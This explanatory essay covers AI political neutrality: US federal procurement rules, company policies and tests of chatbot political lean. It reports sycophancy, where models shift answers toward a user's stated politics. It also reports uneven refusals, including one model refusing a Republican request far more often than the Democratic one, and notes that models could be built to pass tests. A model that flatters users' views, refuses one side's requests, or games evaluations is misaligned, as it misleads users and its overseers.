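People use the term "neutral model" in three senses. For the US government, it is a model that meets the terms of a federal contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta aim for a model that treats political sides alike. The makers of some freely downloadable models mean one that follows instructions without refusing on moral grounds. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, one that writes any speech on request may still favour one party's policies when asked for a recommendation.

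### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It restricts federal agencies to language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The ideological neutrality principle requires a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

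The administration bases its case on the government's role as a customer. Trump conceded in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market, but argued that it has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. His examples included images like Gemini's and a model that objected to "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. An official who uses a chatbot to summarise history or law has good reason to avoid such errors, and buyers routinely set specifications. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes his blunter public statement that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

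The order is narrower than its title suggests, because it bans only intentional encoding, which is what Andreessen alleges. A lean absorbed from pretraining text would not clearly break it. The order also exempts judgements that users can see, and Trump told his budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A company might therefore be able to sell an agency an openly conservative or Christian model by documenting its outlook, although the agency could still reject it as partisan.

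The order names only one dogma, DEI, much as xAI warned its raters about "woke ideology" without a matching warning about the right. The order's definition of DEI covers distorting facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists test claims about both, and a truthful summary of their evidence has to use the concepts. An agency could therefore find that a model had broken the neutrality principle by following the truth-seeking one. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* points out that it is unclear what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice.

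### What vendors have to disclose

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to turn the principles into guidance for agencies, and its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance after 141 days. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI".

Under Vought's memorandum, agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of training and testing, guides for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask about system prompts, content filters and any training abroad. It can ask whether the vendor changed the model to satisfy a foreign government, and it can request the results of the vendor's own bias tests.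 Vought gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test.

Vought set no minimum score for models and did not tell vendors to retrain them. A vendor has to change its product only if an agency finds that it has broken the principles. Under Vought's guidance, agencies should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to make the change. Under Trump's order, the vendor then pays to decommission the system, provided it has had a reasonable period to fix the problem.

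Merve Hickok objects that this approach lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts (Hickok, 2026). Agencies need to revise those contracts only where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. The requirements were loose partly by design, because Trump had asked for guidance that avoided "over-prescription" and let vendors comply in different ways. Vought exempted national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. He also did not require agencies to apply them to free open-source models. His memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

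### The procurement clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that many other agencies use, tried to go further with a standard clause. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the clause around 1 October.

| Version | What the vendor must do | Treatment of ideology | Vendor's liability for decommissioning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI | Reasonable costs |
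| June draft | Ensure that the model follows them | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma", with no example | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set by the contracting officer |
| October clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make factual answers accurate and objective | No explicit ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Up to 25% of the value of the affected order |

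The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was in some ways stricter than Trump's order. It omitted the exception for judgements that users can see, so a vendor could no longer excuse an ideological slant by disclosing it. GSA also reserved the right to test models at any time with benchmarks it did not have to reveal. It wanted to stop models from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies, which would have moved decisions about acceptable uses from the vendor to the government and had little to do with political balance.

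GSA withdrew the demand about refusals in June. But the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) wrote in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new draft was stricter only in its neutrality rules. GSA now listed ways a vendor might introduce ideology, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and system prompts. GSA would reveal its benchmarks only when it used them to justify action against a vendor.

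The June draft drew more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Many contractors resell or build on models that other companies trained. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such firms cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The software company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

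The secret benchmarks worried smaller companies. ACT, their trade association, warned in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that a vendor could interpret the principles reasonably and still lose its contract because an agency, or a new administration, interpreted them differently. The draft also set no minimum time for correcting a fault. ACT acknowledged that companies could build models just to pass the tests if GSA published them exactly, so it asked for a general description of the tests, fixed when the contract begins. This seems a workable compromise.

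ACT also argued that nearly every model would break the rule, because every developer chooses its training data intentionally. This reads too much into the draft, which banned intentionally introducing ideological judgements, not selecting data. But a developer could find it difficult to prove compliance, because it might have to show that it had not meant its quality filters to shift the political balance of the text. A contractor that builds on an open-weight model with secret training data could not show this.

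Civil liberties groups were more concerned about the government's motives. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other organisations warned that GSA had not explained how to measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy" (EPIC, 2026). An administration could therefore use the threat of termination to make developers adjust their models to suit its politics. This warning and ACT's point about changes of administration apply to any party in power, since a later government could keep the same clause and test for a different ideology.

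GSA removed most of the disputed language in October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the unbiased AI principles. The government can still run its own automated tests and can suspend use of a model at any time. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that makes a model's answers materially more biased. The clause became mandatory on 19 October. It covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

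In *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Will quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who considered the original requirement unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new version left less room for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

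The word "unsolicited" exempts a partisan speech that a model writes on request, but clearly not a political comment that a chatbot adds to a budget summary. An answer about deaths in childbirth is harder to classify if it mentions differences between racial groups that the user didn't ask about. Some officials might regard mentioning them as relevant evidence and others as ideology, and whoever writes the government's benchmark will have to decide.

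### The Pentagon's guidance

The Pentagon has kept the language that GSA mostly dropped. On 20 October 2026 its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told military buyers that compliance with Trump's order and Vought's memorandum was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the accompanying templates. Buyers use one to select what a vendor must disclose, another to request the documents, and a third to write the principles into the contract. Each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risks of a particular purchase, so the terms for the same model may differ between offices.

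An earlier, more ambitious Pentagon memo ordered the department's AI office to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying models. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called the timetable unrealistic for such a difficult problem. The October templates, as Harper describes them, rely mainly on documents from vendors. Disclosure is easier to enforce than objectivity because an official can check whether a document has arrived without having to judge whether a model's answer about abortion is fair.

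### What companies train their models to do

AI companies have commercial reasons to aim for neutrality, since they want customers from every party. They can now also show federal buyers their published aims as evidence of compliance.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI publicly describes how its models should behave. They should not pursue an agenda of their own, and by default they should take an objective point of view. On a disputed question, a model should describe the main positions fairly and give more weight to those with better evidence, though it may argue for one side if the user asks. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI divided bias into five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and declining political questions without good reason. By this definition,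 a model can be biased without leaning left or right, for example if it amplifies every user's political views equally.

In its constitution, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people of all political views. It says Claude should use neutral terms, avoid volunteering opinions on hot-button issues, and be able to make the best case for most positions in words their supporters would accept. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic said it puts similar instructions in the system prompt and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a set of character traits. One of these traits is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

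Anthropic is therefore trying to remove the lean with the kind of training that critics blame for it. This could work, because preference tuning amplifies a consistent preference for balance as readily as a partisan one. But it depends on whether the human or AI judge can tell when an argument it disagrees with has been presented weakly.

When Meta said in April 2025 that leading models had leaned left, it also promised to remove the bias. It wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue, respond to different viewpoints without passing judgement, and refuse less often. By its own count, Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. In August 2025 Meta settled a lawsuit from the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who had accused its chatbot of defaming him, and agreed to work with him on reducing political bias.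 A conservative adviser may notice faults that Meta's staff miss, but he is less likely to notice an overcorrection.

The companies' aims are most likely to conflict on questions where one side rejects the evidence. OpenAI wants its models to weigh positions by their support, and Anthropic wants Claude to state clear empirical findings plainly even when they are unwelcome to some people. In a brief statement, Meta promised that Llama would not favour some views over others, but it did not explain how it would separate contentious issues from settled ones. A model trained to give both sides of every dispute could treat a false claim about vaccines as one side of a debate. A company that wants to avoid this has to decide which disputes are real, and its critics may disagree with its staff's decisions.

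These are aims, and how closely the models meet them depends partly on the test. They are also defaults, and businesses that build on the models can often turn them off.

### Models without refusals

Some developers think that a neutral model is one without a company's morals. Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin series of open models, made this case in his blog post *Uncensored Models* (2023). He argued that most chatbots reflected American popular culture and OpenAI's outlook, and that their refusals got in the way of legitimate work such as writing fiction about crime. He also thought that software running on a person's computer should do what that person wants. In his view, Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve their own models, and developers need a version without built-in refusals so that each group can add its own values.

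Nous Research, an American AI company, calls its Hermes 3 models "neutrally-aligned". In the *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024), Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang argue that a model should follow its instructions exactly, and that any guardrails belong in the system around it. A hospital and a novelist could then use the same model with different limits. The drawback is that anyone who downloads the model can run it with no limits.

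Removing refusals would have dealt with the early complaint about ChatGPT and the Trump poem. It would do much less about the lean that Rozado found on taxes and the minimum wage, because ChatGPT was already answering those questions. Even without refusals, answers can be slanted by the choice of facts or the strength of an argument.

Much of that slant could come from pretraining. Nous Research built Hermes 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the smallest version of Hermes 3 starts from the same base model that Tam tested. Nous Research chose the example answers for its own training but not the text Meta used for pretraining. Changing how readily a model follows instructions does not erase the political associations it learned from that text.

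The example answers used in training also add values to a model. For the first Dolphin models, Hartford took a large set of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and removed refusals and answers he considered biased. The remaining answers still came from the company whose outlook he wanted to escape, and they could carry its models' tone and standards for what a reasonable answer includes. Hartford's own idea of bias also influenced which answers Dolphin learned from.

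Training a model to obey its user is itself a value choice, because it puts the user's wishes above the interests of anyone the answer might harm. Hartford's argument about ownership is persuasive when a novelist wants a violent scene, which affects nobody else, but much less so when someone wants help harassing a neighbour. Even Nous Research, which objects to moral refusals, has decided that some are right. It published a test of how often models refuse alongside Hermes 4 in 2025, and counted refusals as the better result in a few categories, including harm to children and human trafficking. Most people would agree with those exceptions.

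Developers also have to decide what a model should say instead of refusing. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. Human experts identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and Perplexity trained the model on answers about them. For the Tiananmen Square protests, the missing material was largely historical fact. Taiwan is more difficult. Its history and government can be described factually, but whether it should be independent is a political question, and Perplexity had to choose how its model would handle it.

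## How far chatbots lean and how the test affects the answer

Companies that aim for neutrality and their critics have used four kinds of test to measure a chatbot's political lean. They make the model choose between fixed options, ask users how slanted its answers seem, sort its open-ended answers by the arguments they contain, or compare how well it handles matching requests from the left and the right. Most results point to a left lean, but its size varies greatly from test to test. In June 2026, one version of Claude handled opposing requests almost equally well on its maker's test, but 43% of its answers on a newspaper's test gave only left-leaning arguments.

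### Making the model choose

A forced-choice test presents a political statement and requires the model to agree or disagree. Most early studies of ChatGPT used this method, as Rozado did with questionnaires in 2023. Such tests are easy to run and produce scores that researchers can compare with human scores, but few people use a chatbot by giving it a statement and a fixed set of answers.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined how forcing chatbots to choose an answer affects their results on the Political Compass. The test has 62 statements, each with four possible answers and no neutral option. Chatbots often decline to pick one, so earlier researchers had told them they must. Without that instruction, the models gave substantively different answers. Their answers also changed with the wording of the instruction, with small changes to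 the statements, and when the models could reply in their own words. A score on such a questionnaire therefore shows how a model responds to one way of pressing it for an answer, and may be a poor guide to what users see.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that language models also tend to answer yes. If a questionnaire contains more left-wing statements than right-wing ones, a model that agrees too readily will look left-wing whatever its answers would otherwise have been.

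Later forced-choice studies are more careful. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote on 1,221 measures from the US Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a large election survey. Politicians, judges and voters had already faced the same choices, so the researchers could place each model on the same scale as real people. They told the models to act as a legislator, judge or voter, but the main results broadly held without that instruction.

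On average the models looked moderate, but the same model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one subject and more conservative than strong Republicans on another, and these positions partly cancelled out. A model that averages near the centre can therefore still lean strongly on abortion or taxes, and a user who asks only about that subject would notice. Aldahoul and colleagues also caution that a model has no single ideology, only patterns of answers that depend on its role and instructions. A measured lean does not necessarily influence anyone either, since in their experiment with voters, conversations with models not told to argue a side had no detectable effect on opinions.

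Forced-choice tests may be better at detecting change than at measuring a lean, because a questionnaire's faults affect the earlier and later scores alike. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. That counts against the idea that most companies quickly moved their models right to please the Trump administration.

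### Asking users what they see

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let the public decide which answers were slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. About 10,000 Americans then read pairs of answers to the same question from different models and judged which way each leaned, making 180,126 judgements in all.

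Both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans rated the slant as stronger. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, followed by those of Musk's xAI. They saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. When Westwood and colleagues instructed the models to be neutral, people rated the new answers as less slanted.

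The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of the study. Partisans usually notice bias against their own side more readily than bias in its favour, so a left slant that Democrats also notice probably isn't just a conservative grievance. But the ratings only measure how answers strike readers, and an accurate answer about climate change may strike an American as left-wing. The study also tested models from early 2025 or before, which the companies have since replaced.

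### Counting the arguments

The Washington Post ran the best-known recent test in June 2026. It put contested political questions to six models and sorted each answer by whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The newspaper reached the models through the interfaces that software developers use, supplied no personal information about the user, and limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

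The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time. Both models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the rest. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in 7%.

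The models sold as alternatives also leaned left. Gab's Arya was left-only in half its answers and gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, despite Torba's boast about where it lands on the political compass. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but was left-only in 40% of its answers. On transgender rights, it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's. The Decoder suspects that someone at xAI intervened on that subject. This is plausible given the company's record, but a single topic is weak evidence.

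The Post used only about 30 questions, so a single answer moves a model's score by roughly three percentage points. The gap between Claude and Grok is about one answer, which is too small to rank them by. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to dismiss, but a different selection of questions might still have changed it, because models' political lean is stronger on some subjects than on others.

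The word limit probably made the answers more one-sided than they would be in ordinary use. A model with only 30 words has to leave out nearly everything, and it might have given the other side's case later in a page-long reply. But Gemini usually fitted both sides into 30 words, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation. The limit may also be useful, because it shows which argument a model puts first when there is little room for others.

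Scoring chatbots by counting arguments also assumes that giving both sides is ideal, which is sometimes wrong. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini gave an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Many readers would not fault the other chatbots for leaving that out. The Decoder makes a similar objection about questions where the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

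### OpenAI's much lower figures

OpenAI also tests free answers, and finds far less bias in them. Its October 2025 evaluation contains about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question to a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On the border, for example, the charged liberal question is why the country funds "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative question contains the claim that the country "is being invaded". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers on the five faults that OpenAI counts as bias.

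Scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers written by staff did not score zero. The GPT-5 models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts made the answers less objective than charged conservative prompts did.

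That last result is the nearest OpenAI comes to reporting a direction, but it is difficult to interpret because the liberal and conservative prompts aren't mirror images. In one charged prompt about family, the user accuses conservatives of stripping women of "basic human rights", while in its counterpart the user asks why young women are "brainwashed" against having children. The models may have agreed more readily with liberals, or the liberal prompts may have been more likely to provoke biased answers. The overall score doesn't help, because it measures how severe the bias is, not which side it favours.

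OpenAI's estimate that under 0.01% of responses in real traffic are biased covers all responses, including those that have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 Claude conversations from one week and found that 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, OpenAI's estimate would imply bias in fewer than one political response in 500. But most political conversations are requests for information, and bias could be much more common in responses to contested questions like the Post's. If those made up one response in a thousand, up to a tenth of them could be biased and OpenAI's estimate would still be correct.

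Even a tenth is far below 80%. Part of the gap may come from the models, since OpenAI evaluated GPT-5 and the Post tested GPT-5.5 eight months later. The standards also differ. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for one side, and its grader, an OpenAI model, has to judge when that is so. If the grader treats the case against the death penalty as correct, it might not flag an answer that omits the case for it. Grading both sets of answers by both methods would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

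### Matching requests from both sides

Anthropic's paired-prompt test gives a chatbot the same request from each side of a political issue, because people often want a chatbot to do something with a political view, such as defend it in an essay. A typical pair, quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic*, asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, strengthens health care and then that the law weakens it. The full set has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task.

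A Claude model grades the results on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both requests get answers of comparable depth and quality. A model that defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence scores poorly on it. The second is whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, and the third is how often the tested model refuses.

In November 2025 Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94% for even-handedness, according to Fortune (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic presumably did not rig its own test, since two competitors' models scored higher than Claude. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 had scored 96%.

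Anthropic then changed how it graded some unusual output formats, which slightly altered the earlier scores. On the revised test, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 puts Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 within about a percentage point of one another. Opus 4.8, the version in the Post's test, therefore probably scored in the mid to high nineties. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of requests, the lowest rate of the three.

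In October 2026 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an audit by the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no pair count, grader or margin of error for this result in Anthropic's posts. If the set still had 1,350 pairs, each model failed about 14 of them. Almost every new Claude model passes this test, so it is no longer much use for telling which one is better, particularly since Anthropic trains its models to be even-handed.

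The site also ran 36 matching pairs of its own, using judges from outside Anthropic. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen, rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34. The other, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each model even-handed on 35. These results are consistent with a score of 99%, but with so few pairs they would be nearly as consistent with 90%. The clearest imbalance was in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which was asked ten times for each version of an email involving a neighbour. It refused the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once.

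Using other models as judges addresses the concern that Claude may grade Claude's answers too leniently, but not a blind spot that all these models share. If they have all learned a weak version of the conservative case against a policy, they may all fail to detect the weakness. Conservative readers might notice it, so the natural next step would be to have people like those in the Westwood study grade Anthropic's pairs.

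### Why the same model can do well and badly

Suppose a model writes equally good speeches for and against the death penalty, but always argues against it when asked an open question about whether the country should keep it. The model would get a perfect score on a paired-prompt test, but a count like the Post's would rate it as entirely left-leaning. Both results are valid, because the paired test measures how well the model argues for a side the user has chosen, while the open question shows how it answers when the user hasn't chosen one.

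Anthropic's second measure supports this explanation. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 28% of answers, compared with 46% for the older Opus 4.1 and 34% for Grok 4, according to eWeek. A low figure isn't always a fault, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side in it. But it means a model can be highly even-handed across a pair while most of its single answers present one view.

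Results on this measure also vary by version. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. The Post therefore tested a version of Claude that was relatively good at this, and an earlier one might have done worse.

Anthropic also ran its evaluation with its public system prompt, which tells Claude to engage even-handedly, while the Post tested Claude without it. Developers who access Claude directly don't get that prompt unless they add it, which Anthropic encourages. The Post's figure may be closer to what people get from a product whose developer added no instructions about politics, and Anthropic's to what they get from the company's own app. The Post has published its code, so anyone could repeat its questions with the system prompt added and the word limit removed.

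| Company | Even-handedness, November 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 94% (Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

Both tests rank the four companies in the same order, although no model appears in both columns. With four companies this could be luck, and the middle two are almost tied. But ordinary readers in the Westwood study, who judged older models, also rated Google's the least slanted and OpenAI's the most. The measured size of the lean varies between tests, but which companies' models lean least and most is fairly consistent.

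None of these tests covers the most common kind of political use very well. Anthropic found that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations. On Election Day itself, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics, and people mostly wanted information such as where candidates stood, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). They were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, where voters have little other information. Any slant in an informational answer would come from its choice of facts, so a tester would need to know which facts were missing to detect it.

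### Answers that follow the user

All these tests are designed to measure a model's typical behaviour, but a model may answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They took neutral questions from national election surveys, then varied the vocabulary, the built-in assumptions, or the information the model was given about the user.

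The researchers asked the same policy questions using each side's terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers moved by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side whose terms the question used. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models.

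Assumptions built into the questions had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. One question about immigration might mention pressure on public services and another might mention migrants' contribution to economic growth. These are different questions, so some of the gap may come from models accepting a reasonable premise without changing their view of the policy. The comparison of terms has less of this problem, although "illegal" and "undocumented" don't mean exactly the same thing either.

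To test how information about the user changes a model's answers, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote 2,700 short biographies that varied in politics, race, gender, age and education. Every model with enough usable answers shifted left when told that the user was liberal and right when told that the user was conservative. Stated politics affected the answers far more than any other characteristic. Researchers call this kind of agreement with the user sycophancy. Some earlier work links it to preference tuning, but this experiment did not test the cause.

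A paired-prompt test could miss this behaviour entirely, because a model that tells progressives and conservatives what they want to hear with equal skill would score very well for even-handedness. OpenAI's method is better suited to catching it because it counts amplifying the user's slant as a fault. The company's models did this when prompts were highly charged.

The shifts also complicate the original complaint about a left lean, because the lean a user sees may be quite different from the published score. A conservative who mentions his politics will probably get answers further to the right than those in a standard test, and a progressive answers further to the left. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations will often have this information without the user repeating it. A tester could allow for this by asking every question three times, as a liberal, a conservative and a user who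 reveals nothing, and reporting all three results instead of an average.

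## What changes when different people do the rating

If raters' own politics cause the lean, a chatbot tuned on conservatives' judgements should answer political questions differently from one tuned on liberals' judgements, with everything else the same. Nobody seems to have published that experiment with human raters, but several studies cover parts of it. People with different beliefs do rate the same text differently, and models tuned on their ratings behave a little differently. It is much less clear whether those differences affect a model's politics.

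Raters seldom judge political answers, so they could have given a chatbot a general political lean only if their politics affected how they rated nonpolitical answers, or if the model generalised from a few political examples to many other subjects.

### How beliefs affect ratings

The older evidence comes from toxicity labels, which companies use to train filters for abusive text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 short online posts. Conservatives gave anti-Black posts lower ratings than liberals did, with correlations of −0.37 for offensiveness and −0.44 for racism. But they tended to rate swearing and posts in African American English as more toxic, so they weren't more lenient in general.

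Specific beliefs predicted the ratings better than political labels did. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.57 with racism ratings. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, which is closer to how companies collect labels. Attitudes to race and hate speech still predicted ratings of anti-Black posts, but political leaning had no significant effect. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, scored anti-Black posts more like the raters who held racist beliefs than like the others. A safety tool can therefore be biased in the opposite direction to what critics of "woke AI" expect.

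For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of a language model's answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each one for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness.

Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals'. If a liberal had an even chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a conservative would have a 56% chance. The gap for sensitivity was about the same. Raters' politics made no significant difference to their ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness, but men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's.

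The choice of answers may partly explain why raters' politics affected ratings of emotional awareness but not of gender stereotypes. Ali and colleagues had an uncensored open model write the answers, sometimes instructing it to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. No instruction asked for a Democrat's answer, so conservatives may have seen more replies that sounded considerate to them.

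The two studies also gave raters different amounts of freedom. Sap and colleagues wanted raters' own perceptions and didn't define toxicity, whereas Ali and colleagues defined it as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on groups. A definition leaves less room for personal politics, which may be why politics predicted toxicity ratings in Sap's study but not in Ali's. That would fit the argument that raters mostly apply someone else's rules. But the studies also used very different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

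### Models tuned on liberal and conservative ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness. Only 208 participants called themselves conservative or rather conservative, compared with 587 on the liberal side, so the researchers used an equal number of ratings from each group. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers.

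The models tuned on liberal feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservative feedback, or about five more passing answers in every hundred. The researchers found no difference in toxicity, but they hadn't tuned liberal and conservative versions on toxicity ratings, so this result shows only that the effect on emotional awareness didn't extend to toxicity.

Models trained on liberals' ratings did better on emotional awareness, which liberals had also judged more harshly. Harsher ratings alone wouldn't explain the difference, because DPO learns from which of two answers wins, and a group that is uniformly stricter will still pick the same winners. The two groups probably ranked some answers differently. GPT-4o-mini may also have judged emotional awareness more as liberals did. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 85% of them, which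 suggests it was generally accurate but doesn't rule out a small bias of this kind.

The experiment shows that raters' politics can affect how much attention a model pays to a user's feelings, a quality few people would call political. It didn't measure political lean, because the researchers didn't ask the tuned models about taxes, abortion or immigration, and a model can become more attentive to feelings without moving left.

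The study also shows how much depends on choices other than who does the rating. The table gives the gap each choice produced between tuned models, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Choice | Quality scored | Gap between models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Female or male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point or yes/no ratings | Toxicity | 0.044 |
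| Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Keeping every rating or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, which is plausible, but the other methods also left less data to train on. An average of three people rated each answer, so a majority vote turns about three ratings into one, and requiring unanimity discards most contested answers. Part of the 0.203 gap may come from having fewer examples. Even so, the method of combining ratings can change a model at least as much as the choice of raters.

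### Raters from different countries

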